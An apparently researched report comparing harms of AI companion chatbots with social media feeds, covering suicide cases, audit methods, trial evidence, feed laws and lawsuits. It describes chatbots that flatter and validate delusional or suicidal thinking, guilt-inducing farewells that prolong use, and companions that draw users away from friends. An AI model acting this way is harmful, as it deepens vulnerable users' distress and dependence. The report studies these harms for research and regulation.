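The cases that prompted lawmakers to act are far more serious than any harm found in the trials. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself after a long romantic exchange with a persona on Character.AI. Adam Raine, also a teenager, died after talking extensively to ChatGPT while in acute distress. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes both cases, along with the death of a Belgian father after a chatbot on Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

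The deaths and the heavy chatbot use beforehand are facts, but other parts of these accounts are allegations. In her lawsuit, Setzer's mother alleges that he became deeply attached to the persona and withdrew from his offline activities. Whether a chatbot caused either boy's death is also for the courts to decide. A chat log records what the software wrote and when, which is more than investigators usually know about a private influence on someone, but it can't establish what the person would have done without the chatbot.

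Fraser and colleagues also list reports of manic or psychotic episodes after prolonged chatbot use. The harm can also reach people who never used the product. Jaswant Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a companion on Replika. In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself, and his conversations with a chatbot were part of a longer mental decline.

They call such cases "sentinel events", meaning rare, grave outcomes that point to a plausible way for harm to occur without showing how often it does. The recurring features are emotionally intense conversations, software that presented itself as humanlike and reinforced a harmful or delusional belief, and the lack of anything that effectively interrupted the exchange or brought in another person. This fits with separate experimental findings on sycophancy and with OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can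 weaken in long conversations. Suppose a man writes that his neighbors are spying on him. An agreeable reply gives him a reason to believe it, he adds details, and the next reply builds on those.

Researchers can't turn these cases into a rate because they don't know how many such deaths occur among users or how many would be expected among similar people who don't use chatbots. Coroners and clinics rarely record conversations with AI, so cases probably go uncounted. Prevented deaths go uncounted too. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide, but neither users' own accounts nor the chat logs can establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

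Fraser and colleagues write that about 0.15% of interactions with ChatGPT involve suicidal thoughts or intent, and that this comes to more than a million conversations a week among 800 million users. But OpenAI's own post gives this widely quoted number as a share of the users active in a given week, which fits the arithmetic, since 0.15% of 800 million people is 1.2 million people. The share of conversations would be lower, because each of these users may have many conversations about other things. The number also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the users' distress. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal, and what matters is how the product responds to them.

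Feeds have also been linked to severe harm. In 2022 a London coroner found that online posts about self-harm and depression contributed to the death of Molly Russell, who was 14. Platforms had selected some of those posts for her without her asking. Other people had made the posts, whereas in the chatbot cases the company's software wrote the messages.

### Who bears each harm

Most of these studies surveyed only users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that when someone gives time and attention to a companion instead of a partner or friend, that partner or friend also loses company and support. None of the studies surveyed users' friends or relatives, so the size of that loss is unknown.

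In the table, "documented" means an experiment or a direct record shows the harm happening to some people, though not necessarily many. "Suspected" means the evidence is indirect, correlational or disputed.

| Possible harm | Feeds | Relational agents | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use than the person wants | Documented | Suspected, since manipulative farewells prolonged test chats | User |
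| Lower average well-being over several weeks | Documented but small, from people leaving Facebook | Not detected in trials, which could have missed small effects | User |
| Less contact with other people | Suspected | Documented in one trial of general-purpose assistants, suspected for companion apps | User, family and friends |
| Unfavorable comparisons | Documented, with peers' lives | Suspected, between friends and a more attentive agent | User and friends |
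| Grief when the product changes | Largely absent | Documented, frequency unknown | User |
| Reinforced suicidal or delusional thinking | Documented for suicide in a coroner's finding, frequency unknown | Suspected from severe cases, frequency unknown | User and family, occasionally strangers |
| Hostility between political camps | Documented but small | Not tested in these studies | The public |
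| Staying only because friends are there | Documented among students | Largely absent, since a companion works without them | User and friends |

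## Which research methods carry over from feeds to relational agents?

Researchers have never properly tested many of the harms they suspect relational agents of causing. More time would help, but some methods that worked on feeds work less well on private conversations. Seven methods produced most of the evidence on feeds, and each depends on an assumption that can fail when the software writes to its user. One of them is the A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and other users another.

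| Method | What it depends on | Does this hold for a relational agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits with simulated accounts | A scripted account gets the same content as a person with the same habits | Less well, because the account has to hold a conversation |
| Re-ranking experiments | Outsiders can reorder a pool of existing posts | No, because there is no pool |
| Deactivation studies | Leaving has little cost of its own | Doubtful for attached users, who may grieve |
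| Company A/B tests | One user's version doesn't affect other users, and everyone in a group gets the same thing | The first part holds better, the second part worse |
| Donated data | Donors resemble other users | Doubtful, because donors have to share intimate conversations |
| Usage logs | Time or clicks measure exposure | Less well, because an hour can contain homework or a confession |
| Surveys | People can report their own use | Less well, because some people don't think of an assistant as a companion |

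### Accounts that have to talk

A researcher can audit a video feed by writing a script that watches exam clips for longer than recipes, then recording what the app shows next. But a script that audits a companion has to be able to hold a conversation, including answering questions like "How was your day?"

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with simulated users. A language model played nine users, most of whom had a condition such as depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder. A second model checked each message before it was sent and could send it back for rewriting if it didn't fit the character. Companion apps often behave differently on new accounts, so each simulated user first had 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges. Most of these apps also don't give outside programs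 direct access, so the researchers' software had to operate a web browser as a person would.

In 1,674 exchanges, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. The rate was 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food they had eaten, and 56.2% when users with PTSD talked about drugs or alcohol. Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity and care, and almost never disapproval, even when a user described something dangerous. The researchers deliberately chose risky scenarios, so 15.2% isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations.

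The simulated user is the weakest part of such an audit. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative and gave all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people would have objected. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users.

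Changing a flight is very different from confiding in a companion, but the same faults in simulated users could matter more when testing companions. A simulated user who never gets annoyed is a poor test of whether people would leave a clingy chatbot.

Simulated conversations can also look realistic individually but be unrepresentative as a group. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) tests for this by comparing the distribution of simulated conversations with that of about 1,000 real ones from 16 areas of chatbot use. It finds that simulators miss some behavior specific to particular areas. Li and colleagues therefore accept simulated users for studying how software behaves, but point out that simulated distress or dependence is not evidence that people would become distressed or dependent.

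### Changing the model instead of the ranking

Piccardi's team used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds without X's help. Researchers can't do the same with a chatbot because it has no existing replies to reorder. Chai's software did choose among four candidate replies at each turn, but only the company could change how it chose. Outside researchers can give a chatbot written instructions, but users can override them.

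The steering vectors that Kirk and colleagues used to vary a model's warmth are the closest substitute. They gave finer control than instructions did. One unit of steering raised the model's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while an equivalent change in instructions raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. At the strengths used in the trials, scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2% to 5% of normal, so differences in competence are unlikely to explain the higher attachment to the warmer versions.

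But steering requires access to the model's weights, so Kirk and colleagues had to use a Llama model far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Their participants also had no history with the model, whereas Piccardi's were using their real feeds, with posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. A company could combine the advantages of both studies by steering its own product for users who already have a relationship with it.

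### Same model, different conversations

In most experiments, researchers assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption often fails for feeds because users are connected. If a new ranking leads some people to share angrier posts, their friends in the control group will see those posts. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes how the Chinese video platform Kuaishou deals with this by assigning whole clusters of closely connected users to the same version.

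Effects can also spread through the software. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a recommender learns from the treated users and draws on content that everyone shares, so the control group's recommendations shift in the same direction and the measured difference is smaller than the true effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a teenager who leaves social media while her friends stay, and argues that some null results in social media experiments may reflect this bias.

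Private conversations mostly avoid this interference. If Theo becomes warmer with the student, other people's companions don't change. Some interference remains, because a company may train its model on everyone's ratings, and a student who spends more time with Theo may leave a friend in the control group lonelier.

But the assumption that everyone in a group receives the same treatment becomes harder to defend. Feeds already weaken this assumption because people's clicks affect what they see. In a conversation, the user's own messages are part of the treatment. Suppose a researcher assigns the same warm model to the student and to a retired engineer, and records both as having had "the warm model". The student tells it about her father's temper and gets sympathy and questions. The engineer asks about his tomatoes and gets cheerful advice on watering.

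Random assignment still shows the average effect of giving a particular model to a particular group of people. It can't show the effect of one kind of conversation, such as sympathetic conversations about fathers, and the average may not apply to a different group of users. For example, suppose a model lowers well-being by 0.20 SD among people who confide in it and has no effect on anyone else. If 10% of participants confide in it, the average effect is −0.02 SD, which most trials would not detect. If half of them do, the same model has an average effect of −0.10 SD.

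Sorting participants by what they talked about doesn't solve this, because people who bring up family conflict differ from people who bring up tomatoes. Researchers can instead randomize part of the conversation. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to emotional topics or policy debates, but each participant still chose from a list of 25 topics and decided what to say.

Company A/B tests may therefore give cleaner results on chatbots than on feeds, at least for the average effect of a new version on a company's own users. But the tests that Chai, Meta and Slingshot AI published used engagement as their main outcome and ran for only about two days to a month. Companies could easily add a few questions about loneliness or sleep to the same experiments.

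### When removal itself hurts

Zhao and colleagues modeled their deactivation study on experiments on Facebook. Their browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new conversations, including ones started on a phone. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among those who gave it up for a day, and the gap was still there two weeks after the experiment ended. A weakness is that 86% of the two-week group finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, though estimates that adjusted for this were similar.

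Those participants used AI mainly for productivity. For people who are attached to a companion, giving it up could have a large effect of its own. Take an invented case in which a companion does its users no good and takes up time they would otherwise spend on sleep and friends. Researchers remove it and measure the change in well-being:

regained time (+0.10 SD) + grief (−0.20 SD) = measured effect (−0.10 SD)

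These users would have been 0.10 SD better off if they had never started using the companion. Someone who read this result like a Facebook study would wrongly conclude that the companion had been improving their lives by 0.10 SD. A company that plans to shut down a companion should take users' grief into account, but that grief is a harm caused by ending the relationship and doesn't show that having the relationship was good for them.

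Knox and colleagues define harm by comparison with a world without the companion. Taking the companion away doesn't recreate that world, because the user has already formed a bond that wouldn't exist in it.

The result would also depend on when researchers measured it. If the grief in this example halved every two weeks, the measured effect would be zero after two weeks and +0.05 SD after four. A short study and a long one could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. A temporary break might cause less grief than a permanent loss, because users would know they could go back.

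Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring grief separately and following people for months. They can also compare the results with trials that give companions to new users, such as Guingrich and Graziano's study of Replika. Those trials have the opposite weakness, since a new user has no bond to lose and may not form one in three weeks. If both kinds of study found effects in the same direction, the combined evidence would be much more convincing than either result alone.

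### Harms too rare for a trial

Participants in Kirk's four-week trial could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. This is reassuring, but only up to a point. If a harm affects a share *p* of users, the chance that it affects none of *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the "rule of three". With 2,028 people:

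3 ÷ 2,028 ≈ 0.15%

If a study of 2,028 people found no harmful events, it would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.15%. At a rate just below that, a product with ten million users would harm nearly 15,000 of them.

Even this limit applies only to harms that someone would notice and report during a month of short, supervised conversations. A man who is starting to believe that his chatbot has chosen him for a mission might not press the button, because he sees nothing wrong.

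Showing that a product causes a rare harm is harder still. Suppose a serious crisis normally happens to one person in 10,000 over some period, and using an AI companion doubles the risk. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A trial of a feed would need just as many to detect the same effect. Only companies have that many users, and they couldn't ethically run an experiment that they expected to cause crises.

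Epidemiologists usually study rare harms by comparing what people who had a crisis were exposed to beforehand with what similar people who didn't have one were exposed to. Chat logs would suit this method well because they record that exposure. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have revealed some logs from people who were harmed. Researchers would also need logs from comparable users who came to no harm, which companies hold.

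### Judging the whole trajectory

Most safety tests of chatbots examine one reply at a time. Li and colleagues argue that this can miss harm that builds up over a series of acceptable replies, a mistake they call "trajectory neglect". In their example, a person keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts, and other explanations become harder to consider.

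They give three reasons why such harm gets less attention. A gradual loss of confidence in one's friends leaves no record that can be copied and shown to others, as a dangerous reply does. The cause is also harder to identify, since a person may use an assistant more because she is already isolated. Finally, researchers have to decide what to measure, for how long, and compared with what. Their argument draws partly on feeds, where the overall selection can be very narrow even if every post is acceptable.

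Testing longer conversations isn't enough if evaluators still judge only the final reply. Li and colleagues want tests that vary the order of a user's disclosures, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and whether the user disagrees. They acknowledge that these tests are costly and could delay useful products, so they would require more evidence for a long-term personal adviser than for a tool with one narrow task. They also want researchers to specify in advance what counts as a bad outcome, because otherwise almost any change in a user could look harmful, including the greater confidence that good advice might produce.

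Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, scored every turn of 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots released in 2024 and 2025. The simulated users combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or a fear of abandonment, with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to validate a false belief. On average, the chatbots' behavior became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. The conversations fell into four patterns:

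- Risk stayed low throughout.
- Risk rose gradually.
- Risk rose after the first turn and stayed high.
- Risk rose and then fell again.

Testing only first replies would have missed the gradual rise, and flagging any bad reply would not have distinguished the chatbots that recovered from those that got steadily worse.

The scores came from another language model. Its ratings agreed with those of individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another (correlations of 0.49 and 0.41), though neither figure is high. Part of the rise in risk may come from the test's design, because the simulated users were told to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once they got one. No conversation lasted more than ten turns, fewer than the student might have with Theo in one evening, so the test can show a conversation going wrong over several minutes but not over two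 months.

### Looking for overreliance in real conversations

Donated chat logs avoid the problem of simulated users. They also reveal more than donated feed data, which show what a person watched but rarely what she thought of it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* tested whether software could detect signs of emotional overreliance in such logs. People first labeled each user turn for 14 behaviors, such as letting the AI judge whether a feeling was justified. Three openly available language models then searched for the same behaviors, and at least one version of the detector performed satisfactorily on 12 of the 14.

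The two failures were statements that the user no longer needed to talk to other people, which appeared five times, and signs that the user was returning compulsively, which appeared once. Both are among the behaviors that matter most for displacement and dependence. The study suggests looking for them in usage records and surveys instead, since a person may withdraw from her friends without telling the chatbot.

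Detectors that score well in tests may also perform worse in real use. The tests contained one example of a behavior for every four turns without it, but most of the behaviors were far rarer in the actual conversations. Letting the AI judge one's feelings, for instance, appeared in about 0.7% of users' turns. Suppose a detector for this behavior finds 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of other turns. About 92% of its alarms would be correct in the test, but only about 25% would be correct in the full set of conversations, because a much larger share of the turns are ordinary ones it could flag by mistake. If each alarm made the chatbot question the user's attachment to it, about three quarters of these interruptions would be unjustified.

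Donors are also an unusual group. Researchers surveyed 303 Character.AI and Replika users, of whom 167 agreed to share data and 130 supplied usable transcripts. After the researchers removed fictional role-play, 114 conversations from 110 people remained, and five of those conversations accounted for 61% of the turns with signs of overreliance. Few of the logs covered a long period. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, half had histories spanning less than about two and a half hours.

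Usage logs without text are easier to share but provide less information about a relationship. Time spent is an imperfect measure of exposure even for a feed, and it may be a worse one for an assistant. In Zhao's study, people with older ChatGPT accounts had a larger drop in loneliness when they stopped using it, but their daily use time made no detectable difference. The degree to which an assistant has become part of someone's routine may matter more than how many minutes they use it.

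Surveys are still necessary because logs can't show how people feel or how often they see their friends. But survey results can depend on whom researchers count as users. When Zhang and colleagues included everyone in their year-long survey, well-being had no statistically significant direct association with how intensively people used chatbots or how much they confided in them. Both associations became significant when the researchers excluded the 108 people who stopped using chatbots during the study.

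### Product changes as natural experiments

A natural experiment uses a change that researchers didn't control. Facebook's arrival at different colleges at different times was a good one, because researchers could compare colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet. Chatbot updates often reach everyone at about the same time, so researchers usually have to compare the same users before and after an update.

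In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 occasions since 2023 when a company shut down, changed or restricted an AI companion. For 19 of them, they analyzed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for events that affected everyone. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of the increases were larger when a change removed something users relied on to keep the relationship going.

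This goes well beyond the earlier studies of mourning, which looked at one or two updates. But Do and colleagues included a change only if it either cut off access to the companion completely or drew a documented negative reaction from users. The results can't show how often updates cause distress, because the updates that nobody complained about are missing. As in the earlier studies, upset people may also have posted more than others.

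A two-week window could also miss slower changes. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found only a small immediate shift in mood on AI companion forums after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, but a larger change in the trend afterwards. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares reviews of Character.AI across versions of the app without following individual reviewers. With that method, worse reviews could mean that existing users became unhappy or that different people wrote them.

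Character.AI's age limit could offer a better comparison. In late 2025, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. Users just over 18 are probably very similar to users just under 18, so a difference between them would be good evidence of what losing access does. Researchers would need to reach both groups and know their real ages, which is difficult when teenagers have a reason to lie about their age.

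### Who gets to read the logs

Researchers can see what a feed promotes by opening an account, and they can usually read the posts themselves. But normally only the user and the company can see what an AI companion wrote. Outside researchers therefore depend on donated conversations, public forums and simulated accounts, each of which gives a distorted sample, while companies hold complete records and choose what to publish. Li and colleagues want independent researchers to have controlled access to evidence about repeated use.

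More access also means more people reading intimate conversations. The logs in *From Reliance to Overreliance* included details about partners and relatives who had never agreed to take part. To protect the donors, the researchers ran every analysis on their own computers, so they couldn't use the leading commercial models.

A company that monitors its product for signs that a user is becoming dependent could use that information to protect her or to keep her using the product. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, deleting it on schedule and giving users control over what the system remembers. Some of the most useful evidence about trajectories would require keeping data for months, so researchers will sometimes have to accept weaker evidence to protect privacy.

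## Which rules written for feeds work on relational agents?

Lawmakers already have rules for feeds, but a feed rule can help with companions only if the step it interrupts also occurs in a conversation. Blocking a midnight notification could prevent a return visit to a feed or a companion. Hiding like counts would not help the student and Theo, because nobody else sees their chat.

### The feed laws and their status

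The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the broadest of these laws. It is in force, and its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, are narrower and prohibit "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents.

New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalizes rules that the office proposed in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked its provision on like counts. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own challenges. California's law at first covers only users a company knows are minors, but from January 1, 2027, companies must make a reasonable effort to find out whether a user is a minor.

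As written, these laws mostly don't cover Theo. Both states define an addictive feed as one that selects among media "generated or shared by users", but the company's own model generates Theo's lines. Most of the relevant DSA duties apply to services that spread users' information to the public, while Theo's messages go to one person. The laws are more likely to cover a public gallery of characters or the scrolling feed that Character.AI added.

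The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could avoid this problem because, as consumer law, it wouldn't depend on whether a product hosts posts. The European Commission has said the act should address addictive design, dark patterns and unfair personalization. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act doesn't bind anyone yet.

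A legislature could fix the definitions in an afternoon. The harder question is whether the tools would work on a conversation:

| Tool | Example from feed law | What it interrupts on a feed | Effect in a private chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content removal | DSA: a way to report illegal posts | More people seeing a post | Comes too late for the only reader |
| Non-personalized option | DSA: an option without profiling on the largest platforms | Ranking by predicted engagement | No direct equivalent |
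| Notification limits | New York: none about addictive feeds from midnight to 6 a.m. without parental consent | Return visits | Much the same |
| Autoplay limits | DSA: indirectly, through duties to reduce risk | Watching on without deciding to | Little to switch off |
| Time limits | California: a parental setting, one hour a day by default | Long sessions | Partial, since minutes measure exposure poorly |
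| Age limits | New York and California: parental consent under 18 | Access | Similar, but harder for general-purpose assistants |
| Risk assessments and audits | DSA: both at least once a year on the largest platforms | Risks that a company ignores | Useful if they cover whole conversations |
| Researcher access | DSA: data for approved researchers | Companies' control of the evidence | Useful, with more privacy protection |
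| Liability for design | US negligence and product liability law | The profit from a harmful design | At least as useful |

### Content checks and the sum of many replies

Removing a post protects everyone who hasn't seen it yet. In August 2026 Meta agreed with a coalition of state attorneys general to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If Theo wrote something harmful, its only intended reader would have read it long before a six-hour deadline. Her report could still protect other people if it led the company to fix the model or take down a public character. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, considers notice-and-takedown applicable to harmful content from companions, but limited by the available enforcement technology.

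The closer equivalent is a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. Appel observes that chatbots tend to moderate this way, often without the user noticing, while social media companies tend to act after a post has appeared. A filter can catch instructions for self-harm, but not harm that arises only across several replies.

Suppose the student mentions each evening that she might call a friend, and Theo answers, "You can always talk to me." This is a kind thing to write, and a filter that blocked it would block it for people who badly needed to read it. But suppose each repetition made her 1% less likely to call. After sixty evenings, a 40% chance of calling would have fallen to:

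0.40 × 0.99^60 ≈ 0.22

All sixty replies would pass the check, yet her chance of calling would have almost halved. These numbers are invented, but any filter that checks one reply at a time has to treat the sixtieth like the first. To tell them apart, the company would have to examine the history, which means more monitoring of intimate conversations.

### What would a non-personalized companion be?

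The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In its settlement, Meta promises users under 18 a similar option. Without profiling, a feed can show posts in chronological order.

In a chat there are no posts to put in another order. A reply that ignored what the student had just typed wouldn't be a reply, so some personalization has to remain. A regulator could choose between several partial substitutes:

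- **Turn off memory.** Each conversation would start afresh. But memory made little difference in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.
- **Stop selecting replies for engagement.** This would have prohibited Chai's method. It wouldn't affect a model that had become clingy for other reasons.
- **Make the default less relationship-seeking.** The same trial found that warmth increased attachment, so this has the best evidence behind it. A regulator would have to decide how warm is too warm, and some people would lose a manner they like.

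A law that simply copied the words "not based on profiling" would probably produce the first of these, which is the easiest to check and seems to do the least. The evidence for the original rule isn't strong either. Switching long-time users to chronological feeds has had little measurable effect on their attitudes or well-being, though feed users at least get a product that works differently.

### Notifications, autoplay and time

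Notification limits carry over best. The message in Theo's voice asking how the exam went is effectively a notification, and it may be harder to ignore than an alert about a new video. Meta's settlement blocks notifications to minors by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. A companion could follow the same schedule without any change to its conversations. Nobody seems to have tested how much this would help companion users.

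Rules on autoplay are harder to apply to relational agents. The DSA has no specific ban on autoplay, but in February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and recommender system breached the act. Appel notes that a chatbot usually gives one output and then waits, whereas a feed keeps serving content. The nearest thing to autoplay in a companion is the cliffhanger farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested. A rule against such farewells would have to regulate what the companion says rather than a product setting.

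Time limits are easy to copy for relational agents. Meta's settlement sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and blocks use between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. AB 56, a 2025 California law, instead requires social media companies to show minors a health warning each day and again after three hours of use, starting in January 2027.

A hard limit on an assistant could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, so a limit for companions would need an exception that passes such a person on to human help. If Theo announces the break in character, the reminder becomes another goodbye and another chance to make the student feel guilty about leaving. A plain notice from the app avoids that.

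The settlement also shows how a rule written for feeds can leave out an AI companion in the same app. The attorney general's list of terms covers like counts, cosmetic-surgery filters and feeds, but not the AI characters people can talk to on Instagram.

### Ages, audits and access to data

An age limit doesn't depend on how a product harms anyone, so it is easier to apply to relational agents than a rule about ranking. The DSA is less strict, requiring platforms accessible to minors to take proportionate measures to protect their privacy and safety. Age limits are difficult in practice because most people who use AI for company use a general-purpose assistant. A 15-year-old barred from Replika could still turn to ChatGPT, and barring her from ChatGPT would also take away its help with homework.

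Risk assessments don't require a feed either. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on minors and on people's physical and mental well-being every year, reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For a companion, assessors would have to follow simulated or consenting users over weeks, since testing single replies would have the same flaw as the filter. Auditors would also find it harder to reproduce what they saw because, as Appel notes, generative models are probabilistic and can produce different outputs from the same input.

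Under the DSA, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study these risks. Appel concludes from earlier social media programs that researchers need lasting access, permission to publish, data-retention rules that suit academic work, and legal protection for legitimate research. Meta's settlement offers another model by creating an independent research foundation. Meta will supply it with data from users who consent, according to CyberInsider, and such consent matters even more for companion chats.

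### Who wrote the message?

If the stranger in the student's video feed gave dangerous advice about coping with failure, the student would have trouble suing the app in the United States for showing it. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

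If Theo gave the same advice, no stranger would have written it. The company's model produced the sentence, so the company looks at least partly responsible for creating it. The company could reply that the student's messages prompted the sentence and that another user wrote Theo's character. This might work if she had asked the model to repeat someone else's text. It is less convincing if she mentioned an argument with her father and the model answered that he didn't deserve her, because that judgment came from the model. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230, but his remark isn't binding.

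Section 230 doesn't fully protect feeds either. In 2024 one federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 didn't shield them. Another appeals court sided with Facebook the following year in a case about its algorithm. Plaintiffs have therefore often sued over features such as infinite scroll instead of particular posts.

Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots. The best-known chatbot ruling doesn't establish this, because the company hadn't relied on Section 230. Wu is more cautious and says it will take binding decisions or enforcement actions to clarify how the immunity applies to companions.

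### What Garcia decided

That ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by Sewell Setzer's mother. In May 2025, US District Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, had argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' output, partly because users have a right to receive speech. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but wrote that she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

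She also let product liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in the conversations, but she dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and other families in January 2026. As a result, no jury decided whether the app caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

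Bernstein (2026) writes in *From Bans to Recalls* that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech. That is accurate, but declining to decide a question early in a case is much weaker than deciding it against the company, and one trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts.

Bernstein argues that humanlike design, sycophancy and engagement features are functional rather than expressive, so a court should review limits on them under a fairly lenient standard. This argument works well for infinite scroll, which a company can remove without changing any post. But a companion's design consists largely of words, so a rule that Theo may not claim to have missed the student restricts what a text may say, even if its purpose is to prevent dependence.

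The company's two defenses also conflict. The more it insists that Theo's lines are its own expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided them. Section 230 has been a major obstacle to plaintiffs in cases about feeds, and separating design from content has helped them get around it. It is a weaker obstacle in cases about companions, but design and content are much harder to separate there, so the free-speech question will probably matter more.

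Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects feeds or AI companions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to promote as expression, but left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. A companion's replies also respond to its user, but the company has shaped them through training and written instructions.

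### Verdicts against Meta, complaints against OpenAI

The feed litigation is further along. The table separates what courts have decided from what people have alleged:

| Case | Outcome or claim | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligence, $6 million in damages (March 2026) | Jury verdict, which Meta has appealed |
| State attorneys general against Meta | Up to $17.1 billion and changes for minors (August 2026) | Settlement that a judge approved |
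| Two teenagers against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube | Ended by November 2026 | Settlements, with no verdict |
| New Mexico against Meta, on privacy and hate speech | $25 billion penalty (October 2026) | Judge's order after a verdict; Meta says it will appeal |
| Garcia against Character Technologies | Most claims could proceed (May 2025) | Early ruling, then a settlement |
| Florida against OpenAI | ChatGPT is a dangerous product (June 2026) | Allegation |
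| Texas against OpenAI | Harmful advice and addictive design (October 2026) | Allegation |
| A shooting victim's widow against OpenAI | ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack | Allegation |

K.G.M., a young woman who says she became addicted to the platforms as a child, won the first of these addiction cases to reach trial. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had also found against Meta, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn K.G.M.'s verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

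The second Los Angeles trial would have tested the claims of two teenagers who say they started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9. They blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other after jury selection had begun (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap settled with both a few days later (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Another verdict could have changed the value of the thousands of similar suits still pending.

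The states' case also ended in a deal, eight days after its trial began. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved it the day the states announced it. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reports that a separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion. That is about 3,000 times K.G.M.'s award, and it came with design changes that no jury could have ordered. But a settlement doesn't establish that the design caused the harm. The $25 billion penalty isn't evidence of addiction either, since Meta received it for misleading Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech.

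Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit is likely to be a model for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers what they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins.

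Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October under consumer protection law. Its suit alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

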